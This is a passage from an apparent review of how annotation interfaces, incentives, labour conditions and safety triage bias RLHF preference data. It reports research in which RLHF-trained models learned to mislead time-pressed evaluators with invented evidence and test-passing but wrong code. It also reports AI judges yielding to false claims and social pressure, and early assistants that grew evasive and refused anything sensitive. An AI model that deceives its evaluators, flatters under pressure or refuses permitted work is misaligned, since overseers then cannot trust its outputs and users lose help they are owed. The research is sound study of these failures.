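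A developer also has to decide what happens to a pair when one annotator marks it "cannot judge". The interface for *VerifyBench* (2025), a test of systems that check answers against a reference, has an "invalid" button, and one press by any annotator excludes the item from later work. That is reasonable for a broken maths problem, but in a preference dataset it would let the annotators most uncomfortable with a topic remove it from the data.

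### Asking for a reason

Some interfaces require annotators to explain their choices. This can slow down careless clicking, but it may also favour qualities that are easy to put into words. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a system for clinical decisions, has raters edit the criteria before they see the model's response, to stop them inventing criteria that suit the answer they like. Raters can still change the criteria afterwards, which weakens this protection.

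Wu's experiment gives a reason not to treat such explanations as proof of what an annotator preferred. It tested for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with another. Wu recruited 50 people through the crowdwork site Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After ten of the comparisons, a page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of those ten cases, Wu had secretly swapped in the response that the person had rejected.

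In 200 cases, the page replaced the answer a participant had chosen with a different one. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Other justifications described the original answer or were too vague to match to either answer.

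This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because real interfaces don't swap answers and each participant had made a choice before the swap. Nor does it show that the original choices were arbitrary. The justification page had no A or B label and didn't show the two responses together, so participants had to remember what they had read. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written justification explicitly mentioned it. Some participants probably noticed a swap without mentioning it. Nine who reported no swaps during the task later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

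The experiment suggests that annotators can't be relied on to catch software faults that reverse their answers. Wu describes one such fault, a scoring bug in the AI-labelled UltraFeedback dataset that went unnoticed for months. After the dataset's maintainers corrected the scores, nearly half of the examples had a different winner. A later section covers Wu's tests of how reversed labels affect reward models.

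### AI judges as replacements

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model chose between two responses and explained why, and Wu then calmly told the model it had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. When Wu asked for a choice without an explanation, four models became significantly more likely to accept the claim, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

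Wu also tried social pressure, describing the model's choice correctly but saying that the other response was much better. Among the thirteen models with valid results, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Wu concludes that AI judges offer no remedy, but the test doesn't fully support this. The models could still see both responses and the human participants could not, so their results aren't directly comparable. Ordinary labelling also doesn't involve this kind of pressure, because the software records a judge's first verdict and nobody disputes it.

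Position bias is a more practical problem because every comparison has an order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four AI judges and found that swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of their forced choices. Developers can ask for a verdict in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, as Bansal and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, but this doubles the number of queries.

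AI judges may also share preferences that people don't have. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three models agreed with human choices about 70% of the time and with each other about 80% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind would not correct a bias they share.

### Highlighting and suggested answers

Features meant to help annotators don't always improve agreement between them. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, studied six trained annotators at Google who had spent six months picking the best of five summaries. A new interface let them click on a word to highlight it wherever it appeared in the article and summaries. Average agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items.

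The highlighting may not have caused this drop. The new interface also asked annotators to rank as many good summaries as they wished, which was harder than picking one and unfamiliar to them. All six said highlighting was useful, yet one never used it and another accounted for 509 of the 1,836 highlighted words. Gooding and colleagues suspect employees may have felt obliged to praise a tool their employer had built. Usage logs are therefore better evidence of whether a feature helps than annotators' opinions.

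Pre-filled answers save time, but annotators may accept them without making their own judgement. *Annotation Sensitivity* warns of this anchoring effect, but its experiment didn't test for it. VerifyBench's annotators saw suggested labels for the main dataset but not for the harder one. A developer could measure the effect by hiding the suggestions on a random tenth of tasks and comparing the answers.

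### Changing people to fit the model

Most of the studies above treat the interface's influence as a problem. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to use it to make people's choices match the formula an algorithm assumes. Participants watched pairs of short paths in a simple driving game and said which one they preferred. Each move took away one point, a coin added one and reaching the goal added 50.

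The researchers mainly compared two formulas. Under the partial-return model, people prefer the path $A$ or $B$ with the higher total score $R$. Under the regret model, they prefer the path with the smaller total loss $G$ from imperfect decisions:

$$P_{\text{return}}(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big), \qquad P_{\text{regret}}(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(G(B)-G(A)\big)$$

$$G(A)=\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

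Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the best score still possible from position $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the best score still possible after making move $a_t$ there. Suppose path $A$ collects two coins in three moves away from the goal, while path $B$ spends three moves heading straight for it. Path $A$ scores −1 and path $B$ scores −3, so the partial-return model gives $A$ an 88% chance of being preferred. But $A$ ends six moves further from the goal than $B$, a loss of four points after counting the coins, so the regret model gives $B$ a 98% chance.

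In the first study, the screen showed each path's total score or regret, but participants weren't told to use it. A real labelling project couldn't do this, because its organisers don't know the true rewards. The second study trained people to calculate either the score or the regret. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

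| Change | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. The third row is a follow-up to the training study. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. In a follow-up to the question study, they added tunnels that moved the car to a random place. Neither of the two new questions had a significant effect in the intended direction, and the one meant to move people towards a third formula moved them significantly towards regret instead.

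These results show that training and displays can strongly affect choices, while wording can have a smaller and less predictable effect. But most groups had only nine or ten people, and the task was a game with known rewards. For a single chatbot response, the formulas are largely the same, so the method may be more useful for judging long conversations or agents that take many steps.

One objection to such designs is that they change people's preferences instead of measuring them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the designs change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying rewards. This is convincing in the game, where the researchers set the rewards and could check what an algorithm learned, but less so for a question about grief or politics, where people may form a preference while answering. Wu cites experiments in which false feedback about people's choices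 changed which faces they later preferred and how they intended to vote.

No interface is completely neutral, since even "Which path do you prefer?" frames the task. But training people to follow a formula creates a further problem, because a closer fit to their choices no longer shows that the formula describes people well. In the training study, people's choices moved closer to the partial-return model, but the rewards learned from those choices led to worse driving than rewards learned from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering rewards from partial returns. Developers should therefore judge such training by its results, and ask whether annotators still endorse their choices once they know the training's purpose.

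### Defaults and their costs

For an ordinary dataset of chatbot preferences, these choices are reasonable starting points:

| Design choice | Default | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | One question that matches the declared target, with a few examples | The dataset is harder to reuse for another purpose |
| Display | Two responses side by side | No record of whether both are bad |
| Position | Random order, saved with each record | Almost none |
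| Style | Formatting as users will see it, with time and tools to check facts | Slower work, and a confident tone may still persuade |
| Answer | A choice with its strength, plus separate "equal" and "cannot judge" buttons | Fewer clear winners per hour of work |
| Reasons | A request on a random sample of tasks, after saving the choice | Extra time for evidence that may be unreliable |
| Suggestions | Hidden until the annotator has answered | Loss of most of the time saved |

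Changing an interface halfway through a project can look like a change in people's preferences. A developer can tell the two apart by randomly assigning annotators to the old and new versions for a while. *Annotation Sensitivity* reports a shift for offensive language from 51.6% to 59.0%. An 80% chance of detecting a shift that large, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 700 independent judgements per version. It would take more if each annotator supplied many of them, because one person's judgements tend to be alike.

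## Pay, time limits and quality checks

Pay, deadlines and quality checks influence how much care annotators choose to give each comparison. Careless or calculated answers cause measurement bias. These conditions also cause selection bias, because they affect who accepts the work and who keeps doing it.

### What each rule rewards

Most projects combine several of these rules. The last column is an inference from the incentives, since few experiments have tested it.

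| Rule | What it rewards | Responses it probably favours |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate (a fee per task) | Finishing quickly | Those that look good at a glance, such as confident or neatly formatted answers |
| Hourly pay | Time on the job, unless there is a speed target | Neither, if annotators have time to check |
| Time cap | Deciding before the clock runs out | Answers whose errors take longer to find than the cap allows |
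| Agreement bonus | Predicting what other annotators will say | The expected favourite |
| Hidden test questions | Matching the developer's answer key | Those that resemble the key's winners |
| Removal from projects | Avoiding a reviewer's disapproval | The choice that is easiest to defend under the guidelines |

The rules can also affect which tasks people do. When annotators pick their own tasks, as on OpenAI's Project Lily, a flat fee per task would reward them for choosing the shortest ones. The reward can also be something other than money, such as OpenAssistant's points.

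### A bonus for agreeing

Take an invented task that pays $0.50, plus $0.20 for matching the majority, which the software estimates by picking one other annotator at random. An annotator prefers the short answer but expects 70% of the others to choose the long one. Honest reporting earns an expected bonus of $0.06, and conforming earns $0.14. Hourly earnings also depend on speed:

| | Four minutes a task | One minute a task |
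|---|---|---|
| Honest ($0.56 a task) | $8.40 | $33.60 |
| Conforming ($0.64 a task) | $9.60 | $38.40 |

The honest reader who takes four minutes earns $8.40 an hour, and the quick conformer earns $38.40. Most of this gap comes from the piece rate, because the bonus for conforming adds only $1.20 an hour at the slower speed. But the two incentives reinforce each other, since guessing what others will choose takes less time than reading. A larger panel would strengthen the incentive to conform. If the software used the majority of nine other annotators, conforming would earn a bonus of about $0.18, compared with about $0.02 for answering honestly.

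Now suppose half of the people who prefer the short answer start to conform. The long answer's recorded share rises from 70% to 85%, a preference displacement of 0.89. Two randomly chosen annotators now agree 75% of the time, up from 58%, so a developer who measures quality by agreement would think the data had improved. The expected bonus for honestly choosing the short answer falls to $0.03, which gives the annotators who still choose it even more reason to conform.

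### What a company can observe

Economists use principal-agent models to study work that the person paying for it can't fully observe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, apply one to preference annotation. The company is the principal and the annotator is the agent. The annotator chooses a level of care, $\eta$, which is the share of tasks they judge properly. On the rest, they choose at random. If a share $p$ of the population prefers response $y_1$, the annotator picks it with probability

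$$\eta\,p+\frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

The company never sees $\eta$. It sees only whether each of $n$ checked tasks passes or fails, and a task passes with probability

$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}$$

The number $c$ measures how much a check reveals. A check that reveals nothing has $c=0$, so everyone passes half the time.

One check compares the annotator's choice with an expert's. Then $c$ is the average of $4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$, where $p_e$ is the chance that the expert picks $y_1$, and $c$ is small when people reasonably disagree. A hidden test question works the same way, but the developer picks a pair with a clear answer, which makes $c$ larger.

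Self-consistency checks need no answer key. The software shows the annotator the same pair twice and checks whether the choices match. Here $c=1-\delta$, where $\delta/2$ is the chance that a careful annotator changes their answer. Disagreement between people doesn't affect the result, because the check compares each annotator only with themselves.

The table applies this model to two annotators, one who is careful on 80% of tasks and one who is always careful. The last column shows roughly how many checks a company needs to tell them apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

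| Check | Careful on 80% of tasks | Always careful | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert comparison, on pairs that split both experts and the public 70–30 | 56% pass | 58% pass | 10,000 |
| Test question that 95% of careful people get right | 86% | 95% | 110 |
| Repeated pair, if careful people repeat their answer 99% of the time | 89% | 99% | 60 |
| Repeated pair, if they repeat it 68% of the time | 64% | 68% | 1,900 |

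Comparing annotators' labels with experts' labels is expensive even on real data, which mixes clear and close pairs. For three of four datasets, Liu and colleagues estimate that a company would need to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even with an ideal test based on exactly how the population splits on every pair. They point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

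They favour self-consistency checks, but the advantage depends heavily on $\delta$. Their main simulations use $\delta=0.02$, which corresponds to the 99% row. The 68% figure comes from the small study of chatbot memory described earlier, in which people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart. If that rate is typical of careful annotators, self-consistency checks are much less useful than the simulations suggest, though still better than asking an expert about close calls.

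The model also assumes that careless people choose at random. But the quick conformer in the bonus example always chooses the longer answer, so they would pass every repeated pair, while an honest annotator with no settled view might fail. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should distinguish people who have different preferences from people who have none, but a failed repeat can't show whether someone had no preference or wasn't paying attention.

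### What a contract achieves

In the model, the company announces how pay will depend on the results of the checks, and the annotator then chooses how careful to be. If $w$ is the payment, the annotator wants to maximise $G(w)-E(\eta)$, how much they value the money minus how much they dislike the effort. The company wants to maximise $\mu(\eta)-w$, the value of careful work minus the payment. Liu and colleagues measure a contract by how far the company's payoff falls short of what it could achieve by observing care directly.

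Two common contracts are a bonus contract, which pays a base wage plus a fixed sum for passing enough checks, and a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. With $n$ checks, the shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under the bonus contract and like $1/n$ under the linear contract, which is the best rate any contract can achieve. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the shortfall to a little under half its size under the bonus contract and to about a quarter under the linear contract.

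The bonus does worse because, as the company adds checks, a careful annotator becomes almost certain to pass and can take less care until they are only just safely above the threshold. The shortfall exists because annotators dislike having their pay depend on luck, and the company has to compensate them for that risk. If they didn't mind the risk, a suitable linear contract would have no shortfall with any number of checks.

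Even the best contract yields less than perfect care, because beyond some point more care would cost the company more than it is worth. The contract also doesn't make the annotators representative of the target population. The model assumes that people are equally careful on every pair, but real annotators probably put less effort into the longest ones. The results come from mathematics and simulations, so they support linear pay in principle but don't show how real annotators would respond to it.

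### The case for strict checks

Bad labels are common enough to justify strict checks. Liu and colleagues cite studies that put the noise in many preference datasets above 20%. If a fifth of labels are reversed, a true preference of 70% appears as 62%, a displacement of −0.36. Cheating also hurts conscientious annotators, who earn less per hour under a piece rate than people who click at random.

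Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to choose hidden test questions. They conclude that a good test question has a clear answer and looks like an ordinary task, and they suggest using between a few tens and a hundred. Their candidates are the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. In the 10% of pairs where a leading reward model was most confident, it matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they examined.

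The researchers then ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some test questions were clear-cut preference pairs, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. The researchers compared accuracy on ordinary tasks between people who answered every test question correctly and people who made at least one mistake. The gap was larger when the test questions were preference pairs. This is good evidence that realistic questions are better for finding careless annotators, but the experiment didn't test whether a bonus makes anyone more careful.

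When a reward model chooses the quality-check questions, an annotator whose taste differs from the model's can look careless. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a check for unpaid users that carries a similar risk. It shows each user one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and gives more weight to the ratings of users who prefer the stronger model's response. The ratings of someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's plainer style would get less weight.

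Developers can keep most of the benefit of quality checks by testing annotators' attention instead of their taste. For example, one response in a test pair could answer a different prompt. Developers can reasonably remove annotators who repeatedly fail such tests, but not those who often disagree with the majority about which poem is better.

### Why annotators might exaggerate

Even a careful annotator may misreport a preference to influence the model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Standard training follows the Borda count, which can reward misreporting.

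In binary comparisons, annotators can exaggerate a preference by choosing the same side more consistently than they honestly would. Suppose a developer fits a separate reward for each of five annotators and averages them. Four annotators mildly dislike a warm tone, each with a reward of −0.5. The fifth mildly likes it and would honestly choose the warm reply 60% of the time, which gives a reward of about 0.4. The average is −0.32, so the developer's model learns to avoid warmth. If the fifth annotator instead chooses the warm reply 95% of the time, their fitted reward rises to 2.9 and the average becomes +0.19, so the model learns to favor warmth.

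Pooling everyone's comparisons before fitting a model limits the effect of exaggeration, because nobody can choose the warm reply more than 100% of the time. In this example, exaggeration raises the warm reply's pooled share from 42% to 49%, which is still less than the majority it needs to win.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that averages fitted rewards. A method is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. However, the paper also shows that with $k$ annotators, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average satisfaction. For a group of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, that is 2.5%.

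The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. It implies that a strategy-proof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule fails when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and the second fails when both options are bad.

As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the annotators' rewards for each feature of a response and use cautious estimates where data are scarce. In the warm-tone example, the median is −0.5 whether or not the fifth annotator exaggerates. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of comparisons from each annotator. The loss in average satisfaction is at most of the order of

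$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. (This leaves out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers.) The second term grows with $k$, so the guarantee for a larger group requires many more comparisons from each person.

The method avoids the $1/k$ limit only under the strong assumptions that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. In the earlier college example, a chatbot trained this way would leave out the grant because most users slightly preferred that, no matter how badly the others needed the information.

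*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists other defences, such as voting rules that are harder to manipulate and labels that carry more information than a binary choice. None of this work shows that paid annotators often exaggerate. A contractor who supplies a tiny share of the data and never learns how the developer uses it has little to gain from exaggerating. Manipulation is a more serious threat on open platforms where companies or campaigners can organise many votes.

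### Documented working conditions

The most detailed recent survey of American data workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, the union for workers at Google's parent company. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The respondents included content moderators and search raters as well as people who compare chatbot responses, so the percentages don't describe all preference annotators.

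The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay averages $11.76 an hour. More than half of respondents also received no pay for qualification tests.

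Sixty-nine percent of respondents had time targets, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. One worker described getting five minutes' pay to review a video, however long it was. Another said tasks on some projects expired after an hour and paid nothing if unfinished. On a project to provoke bad behavior from a model, workers had two hours and earned nothing if the model didn't fail. That rule gives workers a reason to call a borderline response a failure.

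Only 14% found the standards for keeping their job completely clear. Nearly a third said they had been suspended, usually without pay. A former worker at Outlier, a platform that hires people to train AI, said they received a suspension notice for breaking the site's rules and returned three months later when a manager intervened. Another complained that the company treated subjective projects as objective and let a non-expert mark down an expert's work. Under such conditions, workers are safer guessing what a reviewer wants than giving an unusual answer.

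Journalists and other researchers describe similar problems:

- AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. It says that time spent on training and meetings at Outlier is mostly unpaid.
- Pulitzer Center (2025) counted over 5,770 job advertisements from the platform Mindrift in about four months, while many people who had already joined waited weeks or months for a task.
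- ADM+S, an Australian research centre, says that data workers often don't know whether a person or an AI system assesses their work, and have little right to appeal.
- Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that even specialists on $150 an hour or more are easy to replace.

Projects can also disappear without warning. One worker who lost a project this way accepted another on a Sunday evening. The first call was 45 minutes later, and she worked until she couldn't stay awake.

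### Measured effects on judgements

These accounts document pay and treatment, but they don't measure the labels workers produced. To show that low pay or short deadlines change preferences, researchers would need to give the same pairs to similar people with different pay or deadlines. The closest evidence comes from the survey, in which more than 60% of respondents with time targets skipped or escalated tasks because of them, and 33% did so every week. Skipping or escalating long or difficult comparisons would leave them with fewer labels or send them to different people.

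Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied people judging under time limits. They trained small models with PPO and asked people whether the models' answers were correct. For reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers:

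| Task | Source of the reward in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely improved. On reading questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On programming tasks, they wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tried.

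This is strong evidence that people under time pressure can reward answers that only look right. It doesn't show how much the time limit contributed, because Wen and colleagues never varied it. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions, so more time might have helped. But the human judgements behind the first reward came from people with no time limit, so deadlines can't explain everything the models learned.

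In the programming task, a correct verdict earned $9 if the evaluator claimed certainty and $4 at 75% confidence. A wrong verdict earned $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" always earned $2. Evaluators who thought their verdict had an even chance of being right could therefore expect to earn $5 on average by claiming certainty. The researchers discouraged "unsure" on purpose and warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities. Yet the extra mistakes after training were mostly at 75% confidence, where the expected pay was lower. People don't always choose the answer that pays most, so examples like the agreement bonus can show the direction of an incentive's effect but not its size.

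### Annotators who use AI

Piece rates and short deadlines also make it tempting for workers to let a chatbot do the work. Cox reported in 2026 that people training OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do their tasks. This confirms that the practice exists, but doesn't show how common it is or how much it has changed any dataset.

Ordinary quality checks may miss annotators who copy a chatbot's choices. The AI judges described earlier agreed with each other more often than with people. Annotators who copy a chatbot would probably also agree with each other more often than with people, and an agreement bonus would reward them. They would probably also do well on clear-cut test questions. The dataset would then record an AI system's preferences as human preferences, including any bias towards its own style.

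Asking annotators for written explanations doesn't stop them from using chatbots, because a chatbot can write those too. A developer can look for signs such as pasted text or long answers that arrive within seconds, but an honest annotator may also paste notes from another window. Paying annotators for enough time to read would reduce the temptation to use a chatbot without accusing anyone.

### The rater-state hypothesis

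In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that distressing or stressful work changes what annotators prefer. They suggest that annotators under sustained strain may favour responses that acknowledge emotion immediately, offer unconditional support and delay practical advice. The strain could come from upsetting prompts in the preference task or carry over from other work, such as content moderation.

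The effect of annotator strain on a dataset would depend on how many judgements it affected. In one illustration, a fifth of judgements come from strained annotators, and strain raises the chance of choosing the more supportive response by 15 percentage points. The overall share of judgements favouring that response then rises by three percentage points. If that share would otherwise be 50%, the preference displacement is 0.12.

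Shared conditions would also make the data less informative than the number of annotators suggests. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgements carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among preference annotators.

The hypothesis makes five predictions:

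1. Annotators prefer unconditional support more strongly as their exposure to distressing content increases.
2. Affected models show this style mainly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and very little on factual questions.
3. Models trained with different workforces and working conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. On those prompts, affected models offer more support relative to advice or referrals.
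5. When a message is on the border between needing support and needing a safety refusal, such as one that mentions suicidal thoughts, affected models are more likely to engage supportively.

Only the first prediction concerns annotators directly, and testing it requires private company data on what each annotator had seen and when, how long they had worked, what breaks they took and how their choices changed. Public datasets rarely include any of this. Changes in the mix of tasks over time could also produce a link between exposure and preference, so a causal test would need to separate the effect of those changes from the effect of exposure.

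The other four predictions concern model behavior, which has many possible causes. For example, a company may deliberately make its chatbot warmer or change its tone with hidden instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge these alternatives. Their planned pilot study of three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, would test only whether they can measure the style reliably. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for Tulu's new DPO comparisons, so the pilot couldn't reveal the effect of human strain.

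Distressing work may cause psychological strain that changes which responses people prefer. Most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderators, but the Ghost Workers survey suggests that related jobs have similar problems. In that survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62% said it offered no mental health support. These figures make strain plausible, but they don't show that it affects preferences. It would count against the hypothesis if people's preferences stayed stable over a long period of distressing work, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions.

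## Sending sensitive prompts down a separate path

Some prompts never reach ordinary annotators, or reach them under special rules. Safety triage means detecting sensitive or harmful material and removing it, escalating it or sending it to a separate annotation process. It takes several forms, which differ in who ends up judging the responses:

| Form | What happens | Who judges the responses |
|---|---|---|
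| Automatic filter | Software deletes or edits a prompt before anyone reads it | Nobody, if the software deletes it |
| Annotator flag | An annotator reports a message and a moderator decides whether to keep it | Ordinary annotators, if the message survives |
| Escalation | An annotator passes the task to a supervisor or safety team | That team, or nobody |
| Opt-out | Annotators can decline sensitive work | The people who stay |
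| Specialist team | The developer sends some topics to trained people, such as clinicians | Specialists |
| Separate safety dataset | The developer collects sensitive prompts under different instructions | Annotators answering a different question |

There are good reasons for all of these. Reading threats and abuse for hours may cause the kind of strain described earlier, and prompts can contain names and medical details. Some material is illegal to hold. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, note that the image dataset LAION-5B went offline after child sexual abuse material was found in it. Few people can tell whether an answer about a toxic chemical is dangerous.

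OpenAI combines two of these forms on Project Lily. The company told Cox that a version of its Privacy Filter model processes conversations before contractors see them, and OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers or remove too much. According to a guide, contractors should then escalate tasks with "potential safety concerns" or personal information. If a specialist rates an escalated task and the result joins the same dataset, only the annotator changes, but if nobody rates it, the dataset loses the prompt. OpenAI has not published how many tasks contractors escalate or where those tasks go, so any effect of this rule on ChatGPT is an inference.

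### Borderline prompts disappear

Filters make most of their mistakes on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a nurse's question about fatal doses. Suppose that 10,000 prompts include 200 dangerous ones, 600 borderline but harmless ones and 9,200 ordinary ones, and that a filter removes 90% of the dangerous prompts, 50% of the borderline ones and 1% of the ordinary ones. It removes 572 prompts, and 392 of them (69%) are harmless. Borderline prompts fall from 6% to 3.2% of the general dataset, and the borderline prompts that remain are probably the ones that look least alarming. Reweighting can't restore a kind of prompt that the filter has removed completely.

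OpenAssistant is a rare case with public figures on removal. Its moderators reviewed messages that volunteers had labelled as hateful, sexual, inappropriate or revealing personal information, and could delete a single message or everything a user had written. Kilcher and colleagues then ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on 74,781 messages in five languages. These are the average scores:

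| Detoxify category | Deleted messages (3,422) | Retained messages (71,359) |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 1.97% | 0.57% |
| Attack on an identity | 0.65% | 0.12% |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.18% |

Kilcher and colleagues take the gap as evidence that moderation worked. But the averages are low even for deleted messages, so a toxicity filter alone would not have reproduced the moderators' decisions. Some deleted messages may have had factual errors or poor grammar. Others were acceptable, but the project deleted everything beneath a deleted message in the conversation tree. It therefore deleted calm answers to hateful messages, although a chatbot could learn from such answers. The figures measure what moderators removed, and any effect on the trained models is an inference.

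Sensitive prompts can also drop out by accident. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a language model classify 200 prompts in a fixed format that software could read. The model failed on eight (4%), all of them self-harm prompts that the source dataset marked as harmful.

### Anthropic's two interfaces

The best-documented separate safety dataset is half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two slightly different versions of one chat interface. In both, a crowdworker wrote a message and chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply.

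In the helpfulness version, crowdworkers asked for help or advice and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming version, they looked for the model's weaknesses by trying to provoke harmful replies, and chose the *more harmful* one. For these red-teaming comparisons, training treats the reply they didn't choose as the preferred one.

Across all stages, Anthropic gathered about 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. It kept collecting helpfulness data from its models as they improved, but 42,000 of the red-teaming comparisons came from the first model. Most of the safety labels are therefore for replies from a weak model.

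The people who did this work were partly self-selected, because Anthropic warned crowdworkers about upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. This protects people, but it has the same effect as letting them skip tasks. If those who find slurs most upsetting leave, people who mind them less decide which reply is worse. At one stage about 20 crowdworkers supplied 80% of the data, so a few departures could have mattered. Bai and colleagues don't compare the choices of people who stayed with those of people who switched, so the size and direction of this skew are unknown.

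Crowdworkers also had to decide for themselves what "harmful" meant. Chehbouni and colleagues found red-teaming conversations about violent crime and one that asked what the model would write in alphabet soup, and every comparison counts equally in training.

### Why the models became evasive

Choosing the worse of two replies doesn't show that the other one is good. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the winning conversations in the harmlessness data, a random tenth of the total, and sorted them by the model's behavior:

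- **Acceptable (11.8%):** the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%):** the model produced nonsense, repeated the question, or said that it didn't understand.
- **Harmful (43.7%):** the model answered the harmful request or insulted a group, and won only because the alternative was worse.

The researchers sorted the conversations themselves, with one person reading each, so the exact shares are uncertain. Even so, most winning responses were clearly not examples of good behavior.

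Bai and colleagues saw the consequences in training. Many of their early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores well on almost any red-teaming prompt, and it is much easier for a model to learn than how to be helpful.

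They would have preferred a model that explains its objection and tries to talk the person out of the plan, which they called "hostage negotiation". But the interface continued each conversation from the more harmful reply, so the model saw many examples of conversations getting worse and few of them recovering. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

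Bai and colleagues recommend that others ask annotators to choose the better reply even when red-teaming. This approach also has a drawback, because crowdworkers in early trials were sometimes confused by having to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply, and they made mistakes.

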